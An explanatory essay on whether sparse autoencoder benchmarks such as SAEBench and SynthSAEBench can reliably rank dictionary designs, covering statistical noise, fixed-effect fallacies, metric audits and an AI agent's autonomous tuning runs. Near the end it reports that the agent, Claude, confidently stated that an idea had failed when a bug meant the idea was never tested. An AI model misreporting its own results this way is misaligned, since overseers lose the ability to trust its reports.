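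SAEBench's maintainers have since added a second version of sparse probing, called sae-probes, which uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compares this figure with the original's five. But each of the 113 is a single yes-or-no task, so the sample is about 23 times larger if we count datasets and only about three times larger if we count tasks. The larger version takes five minutes per SAE after set-up, only two more than the original, according to the timings on PyPI's *SAE Bench* page.

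The metrics also cover very few latents. Sparse probing with one latent per task uses at most 35 latents, about 0.05% of a dictionary of 65,000. Automated interpretability uses many more, drawing 1,000 at random from each dictionary. A team can't tune a design to suit particular latents in that sample, because every new dictionary has different ones, but it could still tune the design to suit the benchmark's only judge.

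The main comparison of designs uses a sample of two models, with one layer from each. Karvonen and colleagues also scored a set of ready-made SAEs from Google on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. Scores varied a lot by layer. Sparse probing scores, for instance, improved in later layers, while unlearning scores fell to nearly zero at the last layer tested in each model. Because those SAEs were all of one family, the results don't show whether the ranking of designs would also change by layer.

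### Why more texts can't replace more concepts

Suppose a team compares a new design with an old one on $m$ concepts, with $t$ texts for each. Write the gain on text $j$ of concept $i$ as

$$d_{ij} = \Delta + c_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average gain over all the concepts the team cares about, $c_i$ is how far the gain on concept $i$ departs from that average, and $e_{ij}$ is what is peculiar to the one text. If the concepts and texts are independent draws, the variance of the measured average gain is

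$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{m\,t}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation between concepts and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation between texts within a concept. Adding texts shrinks only the second term. With a million texts per concept, the first term is exactly as large as it was with a hundred.

Suppose the dataset is the unit and the gain varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 3 points. A design with an average gain of 2 points would then typically gain between −1 and 5 points on a dataset. The standard error of the average gain from this variation alone is $3/\sqrt{5}$, or 1.3 points, with 5 datasets, and $3/\sqrt{113}$, or 0.28 points, with 113. To include variation across texts, suppose also that exactly one of the two designs is right on 20% of them, which gives a standard deviation of about 45 points per text.

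| Datasets | Texts per dataset | Error from datasets | Error from texts | Combined standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,000 | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 1.34 | 0.02 | 1.34 |
| 113 | 310 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 113 | 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The first and third rows both use about 35,000 texts. Spreading them over 113 datasets instead of five makes the standard error almost four times smaller, while collecting nearly five million more texts from the original five datasets barely reduces it.

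These errors are large compared with the leads researchers care about. If the team estimates the 3-point spread from its own five datasets, a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.7 points either side of the average gain, so a three-point lead over Matryoshka could easily be due to chance. With 113 datasets, it extends about 0.6 points. The best of forty equally good variants would appear to lead by about 3 points on five datasets and 0.6 on 113, if the variants' scores varied independently of one another. Variants of one design usually gain and lose on the same datasets, which would make both leads smaller.

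Repeated design choices can also fit the $c_i$, because every choice is based on the same five datasets. Testing on new texts from those datasets would not reveal this.

The 3-point spread is an assumption. If the true spread were 1 point, the standard errors would be 0.45 and 0.09 points, and five datasets might be enough for many purposes. The calculation also assumes that the datasets are unrelated. If all 35 of SAEBench's original tasks were unrelated, with the same 3-point spread, the error would be 0.5 points instead of 1.3, and the true error is probably between the two. Likewise, the 113 tasks are equivalent to a smaller number of unrelated tasks if some resemble each other. Anyone with two SAEs can measure the spread, because sae-probes saves a separate results file for each dataset, according to PyPI's *SAE Probes Benchmark* page.

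### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language faced the same problem decades ago. Suppose fifty people read ten nouns and ten verbs, and nearly all of them read the nouns faster. The experimenter averages each person's times over the words and finds a highly significant difference. This is evidence that other people would also read those ten nouns faster than those ten verbs, but only weak evidence that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, since a few of the nouns may just have been easy words.

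Edmund Coleman raised the issue in 1964, and Herbert H. Clark named it in the title of a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. In statistics, a factor is "fixed" if the levels in the experiment are the only ones of interest, and "random" if they stand for a larger population. Experimenters had treated people as random and words as fixed. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that words and sentences have to count as a sample because there are too many possible ones to list.

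Clark's remedy was to test the effect against both sources of variation. Experimenters usually did this by computing one test statistic across people, $F_1$, and another across words, $F_2$, and combining them:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

The combined statistic is always smaller than either $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone, so an effect passes only if it is consistent across both people and words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect to see how often each test would find one anyway. In extreme cases, $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. The combined test avoided this but was too strict when the words varied little.

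Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same fault throughout brain imaging. In their main example, 111 people in a scanner looked at 20 faces, ten angry and ten fearful, and at three simple shapes. The standard analysis let the response vary from person to person but treated all the faces in a category as interchangeable. Westfall and colleagues refitted the data with a model that also let the response vary from face to face. They report each effect as a $z$ score, its size divided by its uncertainty:

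| Comparison | Standard analysis | Faces and shapes as a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala, faces against shapes | $z$ = 26 | $z$ = 2.8 |
| Amygdala, angry against fearful faces | $z$ = 3.3 | $z$ = 0.7 |
| Brain regions above $z$ = 3, faces against shapes | 59 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Brain regions above $z$ = 3, angry against fearful | 27 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The estimated responses in the amygdala hardly changed, but the uncertainty around them grew because all 111 people had seen the same few pictures of faces. The people correspond to a benchmark's texts, and the faces to its concepts. Westfall and colleagues note that an experiment with very few stimuli may never reach significance, however many thousands of people take part. For the same reason, the first term of the variance formula doesn't shrink when a team adds texts.

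Another task from the same project gives the clearest evidence that the small number of stimuli caused the large drops in scores. The software chose mental arithmetic problems from a pool of more than 7,000, and the average $z$ score across the brain for arithmetic fell by only 4% under the new model. The average score for listening to stories fell by 45%, and nearly everyone had heard the same six stories. The new model is slightly too cautious with few stimuli. In simulations with 16 stimuli that did not differ at all, it still lowered the scores by about 18%, though this is much less than the drops of 78% and 89% in the amygdala.

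Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, replied that many researchers had misunderstood Clark's argument. According to Schuurman's (2011) summary of the reply, experimenters seldom draw their words at random, and they often match them across conditions or rotate them between conditions, which removes much of the bias. If they do this carefully, the test across people is enough.

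SAE comparisons already have the best possible matching, because every design is tested on the same concepts. A concept that is hard for all designs lowers all their scores, and this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The variance formula therefore uses the spread of gains between concepts, which may be much smaller than the spread of scores. But matching can't remove the $c_i$. If the new design is better at professions than at programming languages, its average lead will depend on how many of each the benchmark contains.

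### When the list is the target

A benchmark's makers could reply that their concepts are a chosen list of things that matter, not a sample, so a design that does better on the list is better in the sense they intended. Westfall and colleagues accept this reasoning in some cases. For example, an experiment on how the brain responds to single-digit numbers can include all of them, so there is no wider population to generalise to.

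In an SAE benchmark, the concepts or models can be treated as fixed, rather than as a sample, when someone needs the method to work only on those. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a model doesn't need the method to work on chess, and a company that wants to interpret one particular model doesn't need it to work on others. In such cases, variation between concepts or models is no longer a source of error, and $n$ is the number of texts or questions. Tuning a design to suit the listed concepts is then a real improvement, and only fitting it to the particular texts counts as overfitting.

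The reply is much less convincing for most of SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues explain that their supervised metrics can cover only concepts with reliable labels, which are a small part of what a language model represents. Few people need a sparse autoencoder for tasks such as telling musical instruments from phone accessories. The absorption metric covers all 26 letters, so it is complete as a test of first letters. But researchers use it to judge absorption in general, including cases like "pig" and "mammal", and spelling is only one example of that.

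Westfall and colleagues suggest comparing two possible titles for a paper, one that lists the words in the experiment and one that makes a general claim about nouns and verbs. For an interpretability benchmark, the two titles might be "Design A separates gender from profession in four pairs of professions on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B" and "Design A disentangles concepts". A team can count texts as its sample if it only wants to make the first claim, but it has to count concepts, layers and models to make the second.

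Concepts are hard to treat as a sample because nobody has a list of all concepts to draw from. The standard errors above apply only to the kind of concepts that people have already labelled. Even 113 datasets provide little evidence about concepts without labels, which may be the ones researchers most want an SAE to find.

### Unlimited activations from one artificial model

SynthSAEBench's unlimited activations let us make the second term in the variance formula as small as we like. But in the standard version they all come from one artificial model, so the sample size is one if the aim is to learn which design would do best on other models. For example, a team could tune its design to this model's firing rates, and the design would still outscore the others no matter how many new activations were used to test it. A single model also gives no estimate of how much results vary between models.

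Generating a new model with the same settings would probably help only a little, because with so many random directions in so few dimensions, the pattern of overlaps will be much the same every time. Designs are more likely to overfit to the settings, so those need to vary too. The ranking of designs held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed some of the settings, which is better evidence than any number of extra activations from the standard model.

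There is some evidence that the settings can affect the metrics. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin trained five SAEs on each of three altered models and compared their ranking on an artificial version of SCR with their ranking by how well they matched the true directions. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.65 on the standard model, 0.90 when the strengths of the features varied more, and −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. Chanin considers this variation too large to come from the random choice of tasks. But five SAEs are a small sample, since the rank correlation between two unrelated orderings of five things has a standard deviation of 0.5. On the same altered models, the correlation for sparse probing ranged from 0.00 to 1.00.

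Testing on more artificial models would take fairly little compute. Training one SAE on the synthetic data takes 20 to 30 minutes on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics card, so comparing two designs on twenty artificial models would take 13 to 20 hours of training. Chanin's longer training runs on Gemma-2-2B took about 12 hours per SAE, so the same comparison on twenty language models of that size would take about 480 hours.

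## Can current metrics tell a better dictionary from a worse one?

SAEBench's better metrics can separate dictionaries of very different designs, but few can separate variants of one design, which is the comparison a team makes repeatedly while tuning. The most thorough evidence is David Chanin's May 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench and SynthSAEBench. The audit covers six evaluations: sparse probing, its larger version sae-probes, TPP, SCR, automated interpretability and RAVEL. It leaves out unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which diagnoses one particular fault.

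### How far a score moves when nothing has changed

Chanin took one ready-made SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection, with 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and ran each evaluation on it five times with different random seeds. The dictionary is the same every time, so any spread in the scores is reseed noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two dictionaries with one run each must differ by at least

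$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because both scores are noisy. The factor $t_{0.025,\,4}$ is about 2.78, larger than the familiar 1.96, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
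| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

A three-point lead on sparse probing with one latent is therefore within the noise. TPP with ten latents is worse, since its smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. On sae-probes with one latent, the smallest reliable difference is only 0.004, about a ninth of that for ordinary sparse probing. Chanin attributes this improvement to using more datasets and fitting the classifiers more carefully.

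The thresholds don't transfer directly to other dictionaries. Chanin repeated this on three more SAEs and found that mostly the same metrics were noisy, but the amount of noise varied. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.007 on a dictionary for a Llama model and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small.

By the audit's formula, averaging three runs per dictionary lowers the threshold to about $2.3\,s$, and averaging five lowers it to about $1.5\,s$. (The audit's text gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.) Averaging five runs per dictionary would let TPP with 50 latents detect a difference of about 0.03.

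All these thresholds apply to two dictionaries chosen before anyone has seen their scores. If a team runs forty equally good dictionaries once each, the best score will typically be $4.3\,s$ above the worst, which exceeds the threshold of $3.93\,s$. The best score will be about $2.2\,s$ too high, which is 0.4 points on sae-probes with five latents and 2 points on sparse probing with one latent. On TPP with 50 latents, it is 0.045, nearly half the TPP score.

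### Scores that fall as training goes on

Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Training ought to improve a dictionary, so a good metric should rise. Sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score all rose. SCR with ten latents fell on both BatchTopK dictionaries, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. TPP rose on all four dictionaries when the evaluation zeroed ten latents or fewer, but fell on all four when it zeroed fifty or more.

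A falling score doesn't prove that a metric is broken. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries with better reconstruction can be worse at separating concepts, so longer training could in principle harm the quality SCR is meant to measure. This explanation is harder to defend for TPP, where whether the score rises or falls depends on an arbitrary setting.

Chanin also compared the spread between the four dictionaries, which were supposed to be easy to tell apart, with how much scores fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio of spread to fluctuation was 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for automated interpretability. It was 1.0 or less for each of RAVEL's two parts, which measure whether an edit changes the intended fact and whether it spares the others. When the ratio is near 1, choosing the best dictionary from a single checkpoint is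 roughly random.

### Four variants of one design

Tuning involves much smaller differences. To imitate it, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested portions of the dictionary the loss sampled at each step. Chanin trained each variant three times from different random starting points, on 300 million tokens, then split each metric's variance into shares between variants, between training runs of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run. In simulations of pure noise, the share between variants exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand trials, so Chanin took anything above 20% as a clear difference.

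Only 7 of the 34 metrics passed. The table shows some that did and some that didn't:

| Metric | Between variants | Between training runs | Between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, overall | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 latents | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
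| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

The seven clear metrics also overlap. Three measure how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, and a fourth is the share of latents that ever fire. Only sae-probes, which counts twice because it was run with one latent and with five, and RAVEL test anything like interpretability. The clear metrics also disagreed on which variant was best. The variant with one sampled portion did best on reconstruction error in all three sets of runs, while the variant with two did best on sae-probes with five latents.

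The large share for training runs in the last row also means that the 0.035 threshold for sparse probing is too low for a team that trains each variant once. Reseeding the evaluation doesn't retrain the dictionary, so it doesn't measure how much the score would change if the team trained the same design again.

On nine metrics, the best variant was different in each of the three sets of runs. With four variants and three sets, this would happen by chance 38% of the time on any one metric, so it adds little to the variance figures. The agreement between metrics is more informative. Their average rank correlation was 0.44 for the four very different dictionaries but only 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants, so when design changes are small, the choice of metric largely determines which variant ranks first.

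### Dictionaries of known quality

A metric could be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, of five designs at seven sparsity levels, on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, whose true features are known. Chanin then built artificial versions of three evaluations. In sparse probing, for example, the task was to predict from a few latents whether a particular true feature was firing, or a combination such as "feature A and feature B". The next table gives the rank correlation between each score and the MCC, which measures how well a dictionary's directions match the true ones:

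| Evaluation | Latents used | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.48 / 0.68 / 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, but its scores saturate near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every trained dictionary scored above 0.99 on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP with ten latents did not correlate with MCC and had a strong negative correlation (−0.69) with the F1 score for correct firing. It correlated better with MCC when the tasks used rare features that the dictionaries lacked the capacity to represent.

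Chanin included a perfect dictionary, whose directions are true features and whose latents fire exactly when they should. SCR with ten latents ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries, despite an acceptable-looking correlation of 0.65. This may be because the evaluation always zeroes the same number of latents. In a perfect dictionary, a single latent might carry the unwanted attribute, so zeroing ten would also remove nine others, some of them useful. A worse dictionary spreads the attribute over several latents, so zeroing ten would remove fewer unrelated ones. This is only a guess, but it would also explain why the correlation turns negative when the evaluation zeroes hundreds of latents.

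Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka led in the original SAEBench study. Without them, that result depends on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, and the audit didn't cover absorption.

One of the audit's control experiments complicates the recommendation. Chanin took a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents and shuffled its directions, so that each latent still fired at the right time but added the wrong direction to the rebuilt activation. Sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857, and sae-probes and automated interpretability scores didn't change, because all three metrics depend only on when latents fire. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. So the damage showed up in SCR but not in sae-probes, the metric Chanin found most reliable.

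The audit's training experiments also used only one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin trained the four very different dictionaries once each and each Matryoshka variant three times, the minimum for splitting the variance. The Matryoshka runs were short, so the variants might have separated with more training. Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin could not check either against known features. RAVEL distinguished the variants, but nobody knows whether the better variants scored higher.

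### Dictionaries with random parts

Another way to check a metric is to see how well a dictionary scores when part of it has learned nothing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built three such baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The first keeps the dictionary's directions at their random starting values and trains only the encoder. The second keeps the encoder's weights random and trains the directions and the firing thresholds. The third, which they call soft-frozen, lets each direction move during training but keeps its cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or more.

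They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, with about 74,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B and an L0 of 160. The results for BatchTopK at layer 12, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
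| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the dictionary reproduces. On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that good scores are not enough to show that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

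The second conclusion is sound, but "match" is too strong. No single baseline matched the trained dictionary on every metric. The closest baseline on sparse probing had random directions, while the closest on RAVEL was soft-frozen. Across two designs, three layers and two language models, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing, 20 of 30 on RAVEL and all 30 on explained variance. With only three seeds, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

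The baselines are also only partly random. Sparse probing depends only on the encoder, and the version with random directions still trains its encoder in full, so its score of 0.69 is unsurprising given Chanin's shuffling experiment. In the soft-frozen version, each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, so a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. That may be enough for a useful edit, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction this constrained has practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary true feature.

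The random encoder is the most informative baseline for sparse probing. Guessing scores 0.50, a random encoder 0.64 and a trained one 0.72, so about 60% of the trained encoder's gain over guessing requires no learning about when latents should fire. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with any given concept by chance. The metric's useful range at this setting is therefore only about eight points. Chanin's smallest reliable difference, 3.5 points, is over 40% of that range, although the two studies used different dictionaries.

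RAVEL has a similar floor. An edit that does nothing leaves every other fact intact, so it would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. The near-equal scores in those settings mainly show that the test wasn't working.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction means that a dictionary has found the true features. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four designs they trained explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. Reconstruction was by far the most discriminating metric in Chanin's experiments, but here it did not reflect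 how many true features a dictionary had found.

TopK also did best when Korznikov and colleagues trained the same four designs on SynthSAEBench. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest direction was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best on the same benchmark, using different training settings and scores. Even when the true features are known, which design does best can depend on the training settings and the score.

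### Who writes the explanation, and from which texts?

Automated interpretability scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the dictionary. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied four of these choices: the source of the texts, the random draw of example passages, the language model that writes the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 latents per experiment, and computed four kinds of interpretability score.

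Detection is the score closest to SAEBench's. A judge uses the explanation to decide which passages activate the latent. For each choice, van der Ben and colleagues computed the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means latents keep their scores when the choice changes, and values below 0.5 count as poor.

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
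|---|---|---|
| Source of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Detection was the most stable of the four scores. The ten best latents on one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as chance would predict. On every score and both models, the four choices together accounted for more variance than the SAE's design did. For simulation, in which the judge predicts a latent's activation token by token, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance on Pythia-160M, while the SAE's design accounted for less than 7%.

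These figures are worrying for anyone who uses the scores to pick out individual latents, but less so for comparisons between whole dictionaries, because much of the noise averages out. Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents and fixes the texts and the judge, which helps explain why its reseed noise is only 0.004. Some of the variation is also legitimate, since a latent for programming syntax should behave differently on Wikipedia than on code.

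The main danger is comparing scores from papers that used different pipelines. A team that tunes on SAEBench avoids this but doesn't learn whether its lead would hold with another judge or text source. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single scoring model and one layer per language model, and don't claim their results hold elsewhere.

Averaging can also hide problems because it gives every latent the same weight. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that, across hundreds of SAEs, the ten most frequently firing latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some dictionaries. The latents that contributed most were systematically less interpretable than the rest, and more often near-duplicates of each other. A random sample of 1,000 latents from a dictionary of 65,000 will usually contain none of the top ten. A design could therefore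 raise its average score while the latents that contribute most to the activation get worse.

### Does a higher score mean a more useful dictionary?

People also want to use dictionaries for practical tasks such as steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it writes, to push the text towards a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether dictionaries with better automated interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. They steered with 100 latents from each SAE, and a language model judged whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

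The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. So in a random pair of these dictionaries, the one with the higher interpretability score is also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54 for an L0 near 50, and was not distinguishable from zero for the densest ones.

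Steering hardly worked for most latents, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. When Wang and colleagues kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence about the next token, the averages rose to between 0.29 and 0.40. The correlation between a dictionary's interpretability and its percentage gain from this selection was −0.07, with an interval that includes zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer well.

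That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The test correlated interpretability with the improvement in steering, not with the final steering score, and a dictionary that already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain. Noise in either score would also weaken any correlation. The first result is more solid, that the interpretability score contains some information about steering but too little to choose a dictionary by.

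### Lucky winners and wrong targets

When a team tunes repeatedly, a noisy metric and an invalid one cause different problems. If the metric is noisy, the team will discard some real improvements and many of the changes it keeps will have scored well by chance, but rerunning with new seeds will show which ones did.

An invalid metric is worse, because testing with new seeds or new items doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose a team tunes its design to raise SCR with 500 latents. If real dictionaries behave like Chanin's synthetic ones, where this score had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality, the team would tend to choose worse dictionaries. Those dictionaries would still score well on new biographies and reviews, however many the team tested.

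None of these studies tested for adaptive overfitting, which is different from both faults. The experimenters scored sets of dictionaries to learn about the metrics, but didn't use the scores to design new dictionaries over many rounds and then check the result on fresh material. So we can't tell from the high noise in sparse probing whether earlier designs have come to suit its 35 tasks, or from the low noise in sae-probes whether that metric is safe to reuse. The contestant who submitted random guesses got scores with no reseed noise, yet the final vote still overfitted the test.

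## What happened when interpretability tools were tuned against one benchmark?

Two months before publishing the audit of SAEBench's metrics, David Chanin let an AI model tune sparse autoencoders against one benchmark for about two days. The model found designs that scored much higher on that benchmark, but Chanin couldn't show they were better on a real language model. Two other automated searches, one at Google DeepMind and one at Sakana AI, held back some test data, so they give a better idea of how much of a gain remains on data the search didn't use.

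### Two days of tuning on SynthSAEBench

Chanin describes the experiment in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a March 2026 post. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, worked as a coding agent on a server, and a loop repeated its instructions whenever it finished. In each round, or "research sprint", Claude picked an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE on SynthSAEBench's standard artificial model, scored it against the known features and wrote a report. Chanin sometimes added ideas to the task file or removed some. Claude could read its earlier reports, and Chanin noticed that it tended to keep building on whatever had worked first. Its scores therefore shaped what it tried next, which makes this a clear case of adaptive reuse.

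The best design in the original SynthSAEBench study, Matryoshka, had an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. Claude raised F1 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, about the same score as ordinary classifiers trained on the true labels. MCC rose to 0.84. To see how much higher MCC could go, Chanin trained a decoder of the same size on the true feature activations and got about 0.87, so Claude had closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between Matryoshka and that decoder.

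The final design combined five changes:

| Change | What it does | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking K | Lets more latents fire early in training, then lowers the number steadily to the target | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
| Detached inner levels | Stops the smaller nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE from adjusting to errors of the middle-sized groups | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from Chanin |
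| LISTA encoder | Corrects the first guess about which latents should fire | A 2010 paper that Claude found |
| TERM loss | Gives slightly more weight to activations that the SAE rebuilds badly | A paper on rare concepts that Claude found |
| Sorting by frequency | Puts the latents that fire most often into the first nested groups | Chanin's idea |

Some of these changes have outside support. Anthropic recommends something like the first one for JumpReLU SAEs, and a commenter pointed out that the Llama Scope project had already used it. Chanin calls the gain from TERM very minor.

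Claude also tried many ideas that failed, but the post doesn't list them. Training one SAE takes about 20 minutes, so a single GPU could train about 70 a day. Without the number of attempts, we can't calculate how much of the gain could come from selection alone. Some of the failed ideas may also have been good. In one sprint, a bug kept Claude's code from ever testing the idea. Until Chanin told it to check, Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work.

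A lucky choice of test activations probably explains little of the gain, because the artificial model can produce an unlimited number of them. But Chanin suspects that Claude overfit to that one model.

### How the LISTA encoder works

An ordinary SAE decides which latents fire in a single pass. Because directions overlap, a strong feature also raises the scores of latents that point in similar directions, and some of these fire by mistake. Claude's encoder makes a first guess, works out what the guess fails to explain, and uses that to correct it:

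$$u = W_E\,(x - b_D) + b_E, \qquad h_0 = \mathrm{BatchTopK}(u)$$

$$r = x - b_D - W_D\,h_0$$

$$h = \mathrm{BatchTopK}(u + \eta\, W_E\, r)$$

The first line is a normal BatchTopK encoder, which gives every latent a score $u$ and keeps the highest-scoring latents. The second line subtracts the rebuilt activation from the original, leaving a residual $r$. The third passes the residual through the same encoder, adds a fraction $\eta$ of the result to the original scores, and again keeps the highest-scoring latents. Claude settled on one correction with $\eta = 0.3$.

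A small example shows why this can help. Suppose an activation contains "dog" at strength 1 and "grass" at strength 0.4. The dictionary also has a "wolf" direction, whose cosine similarity with "dog" is 0.5. The "grass" direction is at right angles to both. Two latents are allowed to fire. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with no offsets.

| Latent | First score | Correction | Second score |
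|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | −0.075 | 0.925 |
| Wolf | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| Grass | 0.40 | +0.12 | 0.52 |

On the first pass, the SAE selects "dog" and "wolf", because "dog" adds half its own strength to "wolf". The reconstructed activation then has too much "wolf" and no "grass". The correction lowers "wolf" and raises "grass", so the second pass selects the correct latents, "dog" and "grass".

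The method comes from *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, which trains a network to imitate a slower algorithm that refines its answer over many steps. In the original, the dictionary is fixed before the network is trained, but Claude trained the dictionary and the encoder together. Chanin was surprised that this worked.

Using more than three corrections, or learning $\eta$ during training, made the SAE explain more of the variance but match the true features less well. Chanin suspects that the extra freedom lets the SAE exploit correlations between features. On a real model, the true features are unknown, so the higher explained variance would have looked like an improvement.

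Claude avoided that mistake because the features were known, but those features also determined which settings were kept. The best correction size plausibly depends on how much the directions overlap and how many features are active at once, and both are fixed in the standard artificial model.

### From the artificial model to a real one

Chanin then tried the changes on SAEs for real language models, scored with SAEBench. LISTA seemed to break with $\eta$ at 0.3, and with a smaller $\eta$, Chanin could not tell LISTA's effect from noise. Metrics often conflicted. For example, TPP rose while SCR fell. Chanin thought that sorting by frequency was almost certainly an improvement, but could not prove it without training many more SAEs. Testing one change properly, with several seeds and sparsity levels, could easily cost over $1,000 in compute.

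The changes may still help on real models. Chanin's later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommended dropping both TPP and SCR, so a disagreement between them is weak evidence about a design. The audit didn't settle whether the changes help, because none of the five designs Chanin trained on artificial activations for it used the LISTA encoder.

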